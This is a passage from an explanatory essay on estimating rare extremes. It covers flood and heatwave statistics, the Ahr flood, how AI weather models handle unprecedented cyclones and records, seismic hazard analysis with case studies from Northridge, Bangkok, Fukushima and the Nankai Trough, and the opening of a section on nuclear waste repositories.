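A 65-year record is unlikely to show which of the three shapes is correct. The expected number of years with water above 3 metres is 1.1, 2.3 or 3.6, depending on the shape, and a record with two such years would be unremarkable under any of them. When the true value of the shape is zero, estimating it from 65 yearly maxima by maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit the curve, gives a standard error of about 0.09. The 95% interval is therefore about ±0.17, wider than the range of all three shapes in the table. Halving the standard error would take 260 years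 of data, four times as many.

### A heatwave above the estimated limit

The shape parameter fitted to temperature records is often negative, which implies a highest possible temperature. In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada brought Portland, Oregon, to 46.7°C, 5°C above its previous record. Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* reports that temperatures across much of the region exceeded the upper bounds from single-station fits, even after allowing for climate change. Heatwaves in Russia and France had also exceeded bounds that statisticians could have calculated beforehand, according to *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024).

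Estimates of how rare the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was, made after the event, vary a good deal. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, called it a roughly one-in-1,000-year event in today's climate and virtually impossible without global warming (*Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully*). *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* applies the threshold method to Portland and finds a heavy tail, with a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. It disputes "virtually impossible" because summer temperatures on that coast are skewed towards hot extremes. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?*, found that the climate model CESM2 can produce equally extreme events in places with similar statistics, but only rarely.

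Weather forecasters predicted the heat several days ahead. They calculated it from the state of the atmosphere that week, so they didn't need a similar temperature in the local record, whereas the statistical fits used only past temperatures.

### The floods missing from the Ahr statistics

About two weeks later, on 14 and 15 July 2021, a flood killed 134 people in the valley of the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany. Before then, the official 100-year flow at the Altenahr gauge was 241 cubic metres per second (m³/s), and the highest measured flow was 236 m³/s, in 2016 (*Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804*, Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, 2023). The 2021 flood destroyed the gauge, but researchers have since estimated that the flow peaked at 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s. Rhein and Kreibich (2025) note that the water spread far beyond the area marked on the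 official map for an extreme flood.

In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) reconstructed how the flood statistics for the Ahr had gone wrong. They fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the 74 yearly peaks from 1946 to 2019. The fit looked very good, with a shape parameter of 0.06, but it implied that a flood like that of 2021 should happen less than once in 100 million years.

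But the Ahr had flooded catastrophically before the gauge existed. Other researchers had used old flood marks and river cross-sections to estimate peaks of about 500 m³/s in 1910 and 1,090 m³/s in 1804 (range 850 to 1,440). Local authorities calculated the flow for the official extreme-flood map by multiplying the 100-year flow by 1.26. Three floods had exceeded that flow in 218 years.

When Vorogushyn and colleagues added five historical floods to the data, the shape rose to 0.26 and the estimates changed a great deal:

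| Estimate at Altenahr | Gauge record only | With historical floods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100-year flow | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s |
| 1,000-year flow | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s |
| Return period of a flood like 2021 | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years (90% interval 2,600 to 58,700) |

Even the second fit is hard to believe. If floods of this size had a return period of 8,700 years, the chance of two within 218 years would be well below one in a thousand. Many small floods still dominated the data, and the curve passed well below the largest floods.

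River sediments also suggest that such floods are more frequent. Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) reports deposits from floods in 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown flood near the end of the fifth century. The researchers judge the four comparable by the character of the sediment, which would mean one every few centuries. Sediment is a rougher measure than flow, since the 1910 flood apparently carried only about half as much water as those of 1804 and 2021.

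Vorogushyn and colleagues recommend basing extreme-flood maps on something like the 1,000-year flow and also marking the largest well-documented historical flood. Their simulation of the 1804 flood came closest to matching the area that flooded in 2021, but still fell somewhat short. It left out the debris that blocked bridges in 2021 and raised the water behind them. The researchers say that whether better maps would have saved lives is speculation, because it depended on decisions by local emergency managers.

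### Mixed storms and a moving baseline

The most likely reason for the poor fit on the Ahr is that its floods come from more than one distribution. Most yearly peaks there happen in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. If unusual weather or a different kind of runoff causes the largest floods, even a century of ordinary winter floods contains little information about them.

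Suppose the ordinary storms in the earlier example have a shape of zero, so that they exceed 5 metres about once in 22,000 years. Now add a second type of storm that arrives on average once in 200 years and exceeds 5 metres half the time. Together, the two types exceed 5 metres about once in 390 years. But a 65-year record has a 72% chance of containing no storm of the second type, and the fit to such a record may look excellent.

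Van Dantzig had suspected something similar in 1956, because the highest North Sea floods lay above Wemelsfelder's original line. Colleagues at the Dutch meteorological institute selected storms whose paths lay within a narrow band of latitude, and these gave a clearly different line, which he used. Hydrologists can likewise fit a separate distribution to each season or storm type and multiply the probabilities, since the year's maximum stays below a level z only if the maximum for every season or type does. But this leaves fewer data for each fit, especially for the rarest type.

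A changing climate also breaks the same assumption. In a stable climate, the chance that the nth year of measurements sets a new high is 1/n, so new highs become rarer as the series lengthens. Temperatures over land now set new highs several times more often than this. The usual remedy is to let the location parameter μ shift with global temperature. But the size of the shift has to be estimated from the same short series, and the remedy doesn't account for the effects of warming if it also changes the shape of the distribution or brings new kinds of storm.

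Sea-level rise is simpler but can have a large effect. The second Delta Committee gave 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 as a plausible upper range for the Dutch coast. If storms still raise the water by the same amount, van Dantzig's line implies that a rise of 0.65 metres would turn today's 10,000-year level into a 1,400-year level, and a rise of 1.3 metres would turn it into a level reached about once in 185 years. Van Dantzig had already assumed that the dikes would sink 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea, and proposed raising them periodically.

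### Borrowing data from other places and from simulations

Old flood marks and sediments extend a record further back in time. Statisticians can also pool measurements from neighbouring places, which helps them estimate the distribution's shape if it is the same in all those places. Berkeley Lab's researchers did this for the 2021 heatwave with a model covering all the region's weather stations. The model has to account for the dependence between stations, because 50 stations in the same heatwave don't provide 50 independent events. With such methods, many temperatures that had seemed impossible fall within the estimated bounds.

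Another approach is to simulate weather that could have happened but didn't. Scientists at the UK's Met Office call their method UNSEEN, for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles". They ran a climate model of the period from 1981 to 2015 hundreds of times, which produced far more winters than anyone had observed. They could then count record-breaking months directly, without extending a curve. Thompson et al. (2017) found a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the rainfall record for south-east England. The chance of a record in at least one of the regions of England and Wales they studied was 34%. If winters are independent, at least one regional record is almost certain within ten years.

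The Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall* says the government used the work in its National Flood Resilience Review. The count has a small sampling error, but it can be badly wrong if the model produces too few or too many intense storms. Scientists can compare the model's ordinary winters with observations, but a good match does not guarantee that its extremes are realistic.

AI models that imitate a climate model run much faster than the original. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* applies extreme value theory to a sample of size 10,560 from one such model. It reports well-constrained estimates of very rare rain and heat without sorting storms by type. It also warns that a model trained on one period may not work in a different climate.

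In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use a weather model to search for "gray swans", extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the record. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was over 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. Emergency planners can use such a scenario, but the method doesn't give its probability.

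For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants for "probable maximum precipitation", the most rain they consider possible at a site, rather than for a rainfall depth with a stated probability. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) counts more than 16,000 such dams and 50 nuclear plants. It recommends improving current methods first, then replacing the maximum with a rainfall depth that has an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year. The probabilities would come from rare storms in large ensembles of atmospheric simulations.

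The term would stay, but its meaning would change. This seems a clear improvement, because calling an estimate a "maximum" when some storm might exceed it obscures a risk that a probability would make explicit. But the chosen probability will be far too low to check against rainfall records. A federal law, reproduced by FindLaw, calls for a plan to update the estimates within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that, taking a changing climate into account.

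### Removing the strongest storms from an AI model's training data

AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they face the same shortage of extremes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this shortage deliberately by training versions of the FourCastNet model on different selections of global weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another excluded every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. A control version excluded the same number of moments, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones.

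Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. The full and control versions predicted the storms' development fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hPa, while those in the real storms fell below 970. When started with a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

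Its other results did not reveal this, because it predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the full version did. A forecaster who judged it by average accuracy would have trusted it and then expected a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

The models did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They could forecast many Category 5 storms in that ocean, though less well than the full model, apparently by applying what they had learned from the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because they work differently. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this transfer between regions "translocation". They examined the storm of April 2024 that brought Dubai almost twice as much rain in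 12 hours as any in the training data for that area. Two of three AI models predicted most of the rain five days ahead. Their training data included similar storms with as much rain in other regions, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

Researchers now disagree about whether AI models generally fail on unprecedented weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on hundreds of thousands of local records for heat, cold and wind. The main European physics-based model forecast these records more accurately than the AI models at nearly all lead times, although most of the AI models beat it on ordinary weather. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, and Zhang and colleagues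 concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues replied in October, in *Beyond the record* (2026), that this pattern can arise without any such problem. The AI models in the test had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day's possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C. On days that break the record, the actual temperature averages 41.1°C, so the forecast looks about 3°C too low. On days above 42°C, it looks almost 5°C too low.

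Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes, using scores that penalise both missed records and false alarms. For heat and cold records in 2022, these models beat the European physics-based ensemble at almost every lead time. As the threshold moved further beyond the record, their advantage shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme heat records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat.

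The reply weakens Zhang and colleagues' inference but doesn't explain the result of the storm-removal experiment. The control model in that experiment had learned to make the same kind of forecast and still predicted the strong storms, so the missing examples must have caused the other model's failure. The two findings are also compatible, because van Velthoven and colleagues defined records separately for each place and month. A temperature that is unprecedented in one place in May may be common elsewhere, so their models could have succeeded through translocation.

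Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI ensemble FGN predicted positions better than the European ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on global weather, that predicts intensity better than specialised regional models do. More suitable data can therefore correct at least part of the weakness.

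Warming creates a similar problem more slowly. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that AI weather and climate models tend to predict temperatures that are too low for today's climate, because their training data centre on a period 25 to 30 years earlier. In two weather models, the error appeared almost only in the hottest predictions. Giving a climate model the carbon dioxide level as an input did not fully remove the error.

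None of these forecast comparisons repeats the removal experiment with a model that predicts a range of outcomes. It is therefore still unknown whether such a model would assign a realistic probability to a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

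## Designing buildings and reactors for rare earthquakes

Earthquake engineers have even less local data than flood engineers. At most sites, no modern instrument has ever recorded a damaging earthquake, so engineers have no series of yearly extremes to fit a curve to. They also have to predict both how hard the ground will shake and how a structure will respond to that shaking, and one prediction can be badly wrong even when the other is right.

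### Calculating how often the ground will shake hard

The standard way to predict shaking goes back to *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968), by the American engineer Allin Cornell. Cornell objected to single figures such as the "maximum credible" intensity because they don't show how quickly the risk falls as a design gets stronger. He wanted a full curve of shaking against return period. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, adds that there is no true worst case to design for, since someone can always plausibly propose a larger earthquake or stronger shaking.

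Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis builds the curve from parts:

1. Analysts list every source of damaging earthquakes near the site. These are known faults or, where faults are hidden, whole areas. They work out how far from the site an earthquake on each source could start.
2. They estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude.
3. They use a ground-motion model, fitted to thousands of past recordings, to find the range of shaking that each earthquake could cause at the site.
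4. They multiply the rate of each possible earthquake by the chance that it shakes the site harder than a chosen level, and add up the results.

In symbols, the yearly rate at which shaking Y exceeds a level y is

λ(Y > y) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(Y > y | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r) dm dr

where νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes on source i above some minimum magnitude, and fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r) are the probability densities of their magnitude and distance.

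Analysts usually estimate how often earthquakes of different magnitudes occur with a rule that Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published in 1944. The yearly number N of earthquakes of magnitude m or more follows log₁₀ N = a − bm. Because b is typically close to 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. If earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more recur every 100 years on a fault system, those of magnitude 9 or more should recur about every 10,000 years, unless the system cannot produce them. Magnitude depends on the area of fault that slips, and most faults are far too small to produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

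Both the slope and the upper limit are hard to establish. In his worked example for a site in Turkey, Cornell used a slope, b, of 0.644, from a catalogue covering 1,953 years. With that slope, magnitude 9 would recur every 1,900 years instead of every 10,000. The slope is probably too low, because people in earlier centuries would have left no record of many smaller earthquakes. Cornell warned that data on the largest magnitudes were too few to support his assumption or any other.

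The ground-motion model has to account for wide scatter in shaking. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 kilometres from the fault recorded values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g in one standard measure of shaking, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cornell's derivation assigned a single level of shaking to each magnitude and distance. Later analysts account for the scatter by treating the logarithm of the shaking as normally distributed.

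The table is for an invented fault 10 kilometres from a site and assumes earthquakes of only three sizes. It uses an old, simple ground-motion model that Baker teaches with.

| Magnitude | Average interval | Median peak shaking | Chance of exceeding 0.4 g | Exceedances of 0.4 g per 100,000 years | Exceedances of 1 g per 100,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 years | 0.10 g | 0.9% | 89 | 0.3 |
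| 6 | 100 years | 0.24 g | 19% | 194 | 7 |
| 7 | 1,000 years | 0.58 g | 74% | 74 | 17 |
| Total | | | | 357 | 24 |

The return period is about 280 years for 0.4 g and 4,200 years for 1 g. Without scatter, only the magnitude 7 earthquake would exceed 0.4 g, which would raise that return period to 1,000 years, and nothing would exceed 1 g. Estimates for rarer shaking depend more on the largest earthquakes, which have the fewest data. The moderate earthquakes contribute most to the hazard at 0.4 g, but the largest one supplies 70% of it at 1 g. If the fault can also produce a magnitude 8 every 10,000 years, shaking above 0.4 g becomes only 3% more frequent, while shaking above 1 g becomes 30% more frequent.

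### Logic trees and expert panels

The calculation so far covers aleatory uncertainty. To include epistemic uncertainty, analysts draw a logic tree. Each fork is a question they can't settle, such as the largest magnitude a fault can produce, and each branch is a possible answer, weighted by how strongly they believe it. They repeat the hazard calculation for every path through the tree and usually report the weighted average.

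An average rate can hide large disagreements between models. Suppose an analyst gives 90% weight to a model in which some level of shaking occurs once in a million years, and 10% to a model in which it occurs once in 1,000 years. The average rate is about once in 10,000 years. Neither model gives that rate, and nearly all of it comes from the model that the analyst thinks is probably wrong.

The nuclear industry chooses the weights through a procedure named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which described it in 1997. Specialists present and defend rival models at workshops, and a smaller team then builds a tree meant to represent the full range of defensible views, including those its members don't share. A separate panel reviews the process. According to *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024), the industry also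 uses these studies as its formal way of testing and evaluating hazard models. The workshops are good at exposing disagreement but less likely to catch a mistake that all the specialists share.

### From shaking to collapse

Engineers can test how structures respond to earthquakes on shake tables. The largest, E-Defense in Japan, measures 20 by 15 metres and can reproduce recorded earthquakes under a building weighing up to 1,200 tonnes. It can hold a full-size house or a small block of flats, but not a 30-storey tower. For tall buildings, engineers test joints, walls and scale models, and use simulations to combine the results.

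Most buildings are not meant to survive a severe earthquake undamaged. In ductile design, chosen parts bend and stretch permanently without breaking, which absorbs energy and limits the force on the rest of the building. Engineers can then design for a smaller force than a perfectly elastic building would experience. Slides from IRIDeS (2025), a disaster research institute at Tohoku University, show that the traditional calculation for concrete core walls in Thailand divides the elastic force by five. Using this smaller force is justified only if the wall is ductile, which depends on details such as the steel reinforcement at its edges.

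A fragility curve gives the probability that a structure will fail at each level of shaking x. Engineers often use

P(collapse | x) = Φ[ln(x/θ)/β]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the shaking at which half of such buildings would collapse, and β describes the spread. They fit θ and β to tests, simulations and surveys of earthquake damage. Combining the fragility curve with the hazard curve gives a yearly rate of collapse.

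Since 2010, the main US design standard has set a target collapse risk of at most about 1% in 50 years for ordinary buildings, with higher risks allowed near some very active faults. It assumes a 10% chance of collapse at the "maximum considered" shaking. Suppose that shaking has a return period of 2,475 years, that shaking twice as strong is four times rarer, and that β, the logarithmic standard deviation of the shaking that causes collapse, is 0.6. The risk is then 0.9% in 50 years, and about a quarter of it comes from shaking weaker than the maximum considered level. If the building is only half as strong as the engineers think, the risk rises to 3.5%, even if the hazard calculation is perfect.

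### The steel frames that cracked at Northridge

Before 1994, engineers considered welded steel frames among the safest structures in an earthquake. The beams were supposed to bend near the columns while the welds held. After the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994, inspectors found cracked connections in more than 100 buildings with these frames. None had collapsed, and many looked undamaged until workers removed the ceilings and fireproofing. Some of the welds had broken before the steel around them bent at all.

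Engineers had tested such connections since the 1960s, with mostly good early results. But the beams in the influential early tests were at most about 60 centimetres deep. To save money, designers later used fewer, heavier frames with beams around 90 centimetres deep. Many fabricators had also adopted a faster welding process that left brittle metal in the joint, and the steel bars they left in place behind the welds created notches where cracks could start. The connections still looked like the tested ones, but the changes in size and materials affected how they broke. Experiments at the University of Texas had found that large connections could fail early, but the results were published in 1993, too late to change the design of existing buildings.

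After Northridge, a six-year research programme reproduced the fractures at full size and developed better connections. US rules now require tests of each type of connection under repeated bending, and the test beam must be at least 90% as deep as the one in the building. Such an explicit limit on extrapolation is unusual among the fields covered so far. But it controls only the variables that engineers now know to be important, so a connection that passes could still fail for a reason they haven't identified.

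### Bangkok's towers in March 2025

On 28 March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar shook Bangkok, about 1,000 kilometres from the epicentre. Engineers had expected something like this because Bangkok stands on a deep basin of soft soil that amplifies slow shaking. Designers of the city's tall buildings have had to allow for distant earthquakes since 2007. Ornthammarath's *Seismic Hazard from Distant Earthquake for Bangkok* explains that the Thai standard bases its maximum considered shaking on a 2,475-year return period.

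The ground shook less than the standard's design level, but tall buildings suffered more damage than engineers expected. Warnitchai (2025), in *Understanding Earthquake Risk in Thailand*, reports minor to severe damage to partitions, ceilings and lifts in several hundred of them, and significant damage to structural walls in about ten. He used rooftop instruments and video clips to measure how the buildings swayed. Their damping ratio, which describes how quickly vibrations die away, was about 1% instead of the 2.5% in the Thai standard. In steady resonance, a building's motion is inversely proportional to this ratio, so a tower could sway up to 2.5 times as far as the standard's value implies. An earthquake would usually end before the full difference built up.

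Warnitchai and slides from IRIDeS (2025) both report that the shaking did not exceed the design level for tall buildings, though the slides put it closer to that level than Warnitchai's wording suggests. One earthquake below the design level is weak evidence that the hazard estimate is right, but much better evidence about the damping, which Warnitchai could measure directly.

Researchers already had reason to doubt the 2.5% damping figure. Miranda and Girmay (2025), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Seismic Response of Tall Buildings*, cite a 2021 analysis of 154 instrumented buildings in California, in which damping was typically around 1% or lower in buildings taller than 200 metres. They also list factors that combined with low damping, including resonance in the deep soil and a rupture that ran about 480 kilometres south, to within about 600 kilometres of the city. They say some of these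 factors would have been difficult to predict five years earlier.

The unfinished State Audit Office tower, the only building in Thailand to collapse completely, is a poor test of the Thai standard because the tower didn't comply with it. The Nation's *SAO releases one-year report on building collapse, cites four main causes* (2026) summarises the official findings. The collapse began in the shear walls of the lowest four floors. Concrete samples from the walls were weaker than required, the construction drawings specified a weaker building than the law required, and some reinforcing bars were too short. Prosecutors have indicted 23 people and companies.

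At least 92 people died there, according to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted in a case* (2026), while Miranda and Girmay give 96. The executive was convicted in November 2026 of operating a business illegally, and proceedings over the collapse itself continue. A fragility curve for buildings that meet the standard would not have covered this tower. A realistic estimate of a city's risk must also include the chance that builders ignore the design rules.

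### Tohoku and the Fukushima tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The official assessment had divided the offshore trench into segments and put the largest expected earthquake there at about magnitude 8.2, which would have released roughly a twentieth of the energy. The probability density in the hazard equation had therefore been zero at magnitude 9.1. Geologists had found sand far inland near Sendai from a huge tsunami in 869, but the national hazard map did not yet account for this evidence.

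The underestimate affected the two main hazards very differently. Miranda and Girmay note that rapid shaking tends to level off as magnitude increases. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the shaking exceeded the design value at three of the six reactors, by about a quarter at most, and the operating reactors shut down automatically. Most investigators concluded that the shaking did no critical damage, though a parliamentary inquiry did not rule out such damage.

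The error in the tsunami estimate was far larger. The plant's original design assumed a wave of 3.1 metres, based on a tsunami from Chile in 1960, and the operator, TEPCO, raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2011 the water reached 14 to 15 metres at the site, which was 10 metres above the sea. It flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. Elsewhere on the coast, the tsunami poured over 10-metre seawalls (Royal Astronomical Society's *Asking tough questions to improve earthquake hazard assessment*).

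TEPCO had a better prediction by 2008, when its engineers calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres. They used a government assessment that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. Managers asked for more study and did not build new defences. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre, but its builders had placed it nearly 15 metres above the sea. The earthquake lowered the coast there by about a metre, and the 13-metre tsunami stopped less than a metre below the site. The extra height gave the plant a safety margin against an earthquake that the official model had excluded.

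### Bad maps or bad luck

Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, treat Tohoku as part of a pattern, because the 2008 Wenchuan and 2010 Haiti earthquakes also struck areas that maps showed as relatively safe. They argue that the record of large earthquakes is nearly always too short to show where and when such earthquakes tend to occur, so mapmakers fill the gaps with their preconceptions. They recommend publishing the maps' uncertainties and testing the maps against simple alternatives, such as one that gives a whole region the same hazard. Stein and Friedrich (2014) add another example, the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, which shook the city harder than predicted for the next 10,000 years.

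In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) reply to earlier versions of this criticism, which Geller and Stein's group published in 2011. They accuse the critics of confusing observations of where earthquakes happen with calculations of how often the ground will shake. They also warn that abandoning the method would have important consequences, because engineers use it to set the shaking that structures must withstand.

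Even with a good map, shaking should exceed the estimates at some sites. If 100 independent sites each have a correct 475-year estimate, about ten of them should experience stronger shaking within 50 years. Among 1,000 independent cities, shaking should exceed the 10,000-year level in one city about every ten years. Christchurch alone therefore proves little, especially since critics pick their examples from disasters. Stein acknowledges in *Bad Maps or Bad Luck* that these earthquakes might be rare events that should not count against the maps.

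The official model had left the Tohoku earthquake out altogether, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the model's failure. The error was in the inputs and doesn't refute Cornell's equation, which would have given a different answer with a larger maximum magnitude. But users rely on the whole estimate, which is unreliable if experts using the method regularly exclude the earthquakes that happen. After 2011, Japan's mapmakers raised their hazard estimate for the coast that had just been hit. The new map fits the Tohoku earthquake better, but that earthquake can no longer serve as an out-of-sample test of the map.

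Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2016) go further and object that governments and industry have relied on the method for almost 50 years although no objective test has ever validated it. *A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014) is milder, finding that testing was still not standard practice and that specialists had not agreed on how to do it. This criticism seems stronger than the critics' lists of individual disasters. Overestimates also do harm, as Eos' *Reality check seismic hazard models you can trust* points out, because they lead people to pay for excessive protection.

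### Balanced rocks and impossible shaking

In some deserts and on some old coastlines, boulders stand on bases so narrow that strong shaking would topple them. Geologists can calculate the shaking needed to topple such a rock, and estimate from isotopes in its surface how long it has stood there. Suppose a rock would fall at 0.3 g and has been in place for 10,000 years. If a hazard model gives 0.3 g a return period of 1,000 years, the chance that the rock would still be standing is about 1 in 22,000. Either the model overestimates how often such shaking occurs, or the estimate of the rock's age or stability is wrong.

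Anna Rood and colleagues applied this idea in 2020 to rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They removed the branches of the logic tree that were inconsistent with the rocks, which lowered the average estimate of 10,000-year shaking by 27% and nearly halved its uncertainty. This is one of the few direct checks on estimates of shaking over such long periods, but a standing rock can show only that an estimate is too high, not that it is too low. The check also depends on the rock having had roughly its present shape for most of that time.

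Physics provides another check at much lower probabilities. For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, analysts extended the hazard curve down to a yearly probability of one in 100 million. The normal distribution they used for the logarithm of the shaking has no upper limit, so the predicted shaking kept increasing. The same thing happens in Baker's teaching model. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake that occurs 3 kilometres from a site every 10,000 years, the median shaking is 0.56 g, but the 100-million-year level is 4.7 g. The increase comes entirely from the far tail of the distribution, which nobody has enough recordings to check.

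Joe Andrews, Thomas Hanks and John Whitney calculated in 2007 how fast the ground at the Yucca Mountain repository could possibly move, given the stress that the crust can store and the rock can transmit. Their limit for horizontal motion was 3.6 metres per second. The hazard analysis gave higher speeds at yearly probabilities below one in a million. Balanced rocks on the mountain were also evidence against extreme shaking in the past. Baker notes that a physical limit may matter for structures like waste repositories but has no practical effect on ordinary buildings, whose designers consider shaking that occurs every few thousand years.

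### Forecasts that scientists register in advance

Seismologists can also test the part of the calculation that predicts earthquakes. In the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, forecasters state in advance how many earthquakes they expect in each small area and magnitude range. If a forecast gives λᵢ earthquakes for cell i and nᵢ occur, its score under the usual assumption is

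Σᵢ (nᵢ ln λᵢ − λᵢ − ln nᵢ!)

and higher is better. Testers also simulate many possible sets of earthquakes from the forecast, to see whether the real score is unusually low for a correct model.

Errors in measured magnitudes can cause a test to reject a good earthquake model. *Magnitude Uncertainties Impact Seismic Rate Estimates, Forecasts and Predictability Experiments* (2007) shows that these errors distort short-term forecasts, which then fail tests more often than the nominal error rate allows. *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (Molchan, 2011) argues that tests for hazard analysis would be more efficient if they used coarser summaries of where earthquakes occur instead of scoring every small grid cell.

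In an early experiment, rival models forecast California's earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above from 2006 to 2010. Thirty-one occurred, and a model based on the locations of past small earthquakes did best. It succeeded out of sample, but mostly for moderate earthquakes. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so at the same rate a magnitude 8 would occur about every 160 years. Nobody can therefore collect a comparable record for the earthquakes that dominate the design of a reactor.

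### Japan's revised odds for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast, has produced a great earthquake every 90 to 150 years, most recently in the 1940s. If these earthquakes came at random, as Cornell assumed for simplicity, the chance of one in any 30 years would be between 18% and 28%. Cornell knew this assumption conflicts with the idea that a fault needs time to rebuild stress after it slips.

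Japan's Earthquake Research Committee has used two models in which stress builds up between earthquakes. One assumes that stress accumulates steadily, with random variation, and requires only the dates of past earthquakes. The other also assumes that a larger slip leads to a longer wait before the next earthquake. It measures slip by how far each earthquake raised the harbour at Murotsu, and the relation is based on only two complete intervals, from 1707 to 1854 and from 1854 to 1946.

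In 2013 these models gave 30-year probabilities of 10–30% and 60–70%. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion acknowledges in *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025) that the main text of its 2013 assessment gave only the higher range and put the lower one in the explanatory notes. By January 2025 the headline figure had risen to about 80%.

That September the committee revised the probability to 60–90% or higher and published the other model's estimate of 20–50% beside it, according to JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) attributes the wider range to unreliable uplift measurements and to evidence that strain does not accumulate at a constant rate. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said that neither model was scientifically better, but advised officials who need a number to emphasise the higher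 one, on the principle that people should act when in doubt.

Publishing both ranges is clearly better than combining them in a logic tree with equal weights, which would have given a single figure of around 55% and hidden the disagreement. The advice to emphasise the higher range is a choice about how to prepare, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the higher range is more accurate.

The evidence behind both models is still changing. In July 2026, South China Morning Post's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* reported on a seabed study that found the locked part of the fault to be less fixed than scientists had believed. In November, the University of Tokyo's *Underwater record of “hidden” disasters discovered* reported traces of previously undetected disasters in a sediment core from the Kumano Sea, which lies above the trough. If any of these turn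 out to be great Nankai earthquakes missing from the historical list, the model that relies only on earthquake dates will need a shorter average interval.

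## Judging nuclear waste repositories over hundreds of thousands of years

A nuclear waste repository is a set of deep tunnels where engineers plan to leave the waste permanently. They have to predict how metal, clay, rock and groundwater will interact for at least 100,000 years, about 20 times the length of written history, but they can test the materials for a few decades at most. They also have to consider events that could disturb the repository, such as earthquakes. At Yucca Mountain, a rule let analysts leave out an event only if it had less than one chance in 10,000 of happening within 10,000 years, so they extended their earthquake estimates to a yearly probability of one in 100 million.

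### Why the waste needs so long

Spent reactor fuel contains substances that decay at very different rates. If a substance has a half-life of T years, the share left after t years is 2^(−t/T).

| Substance | Half-life | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 100,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
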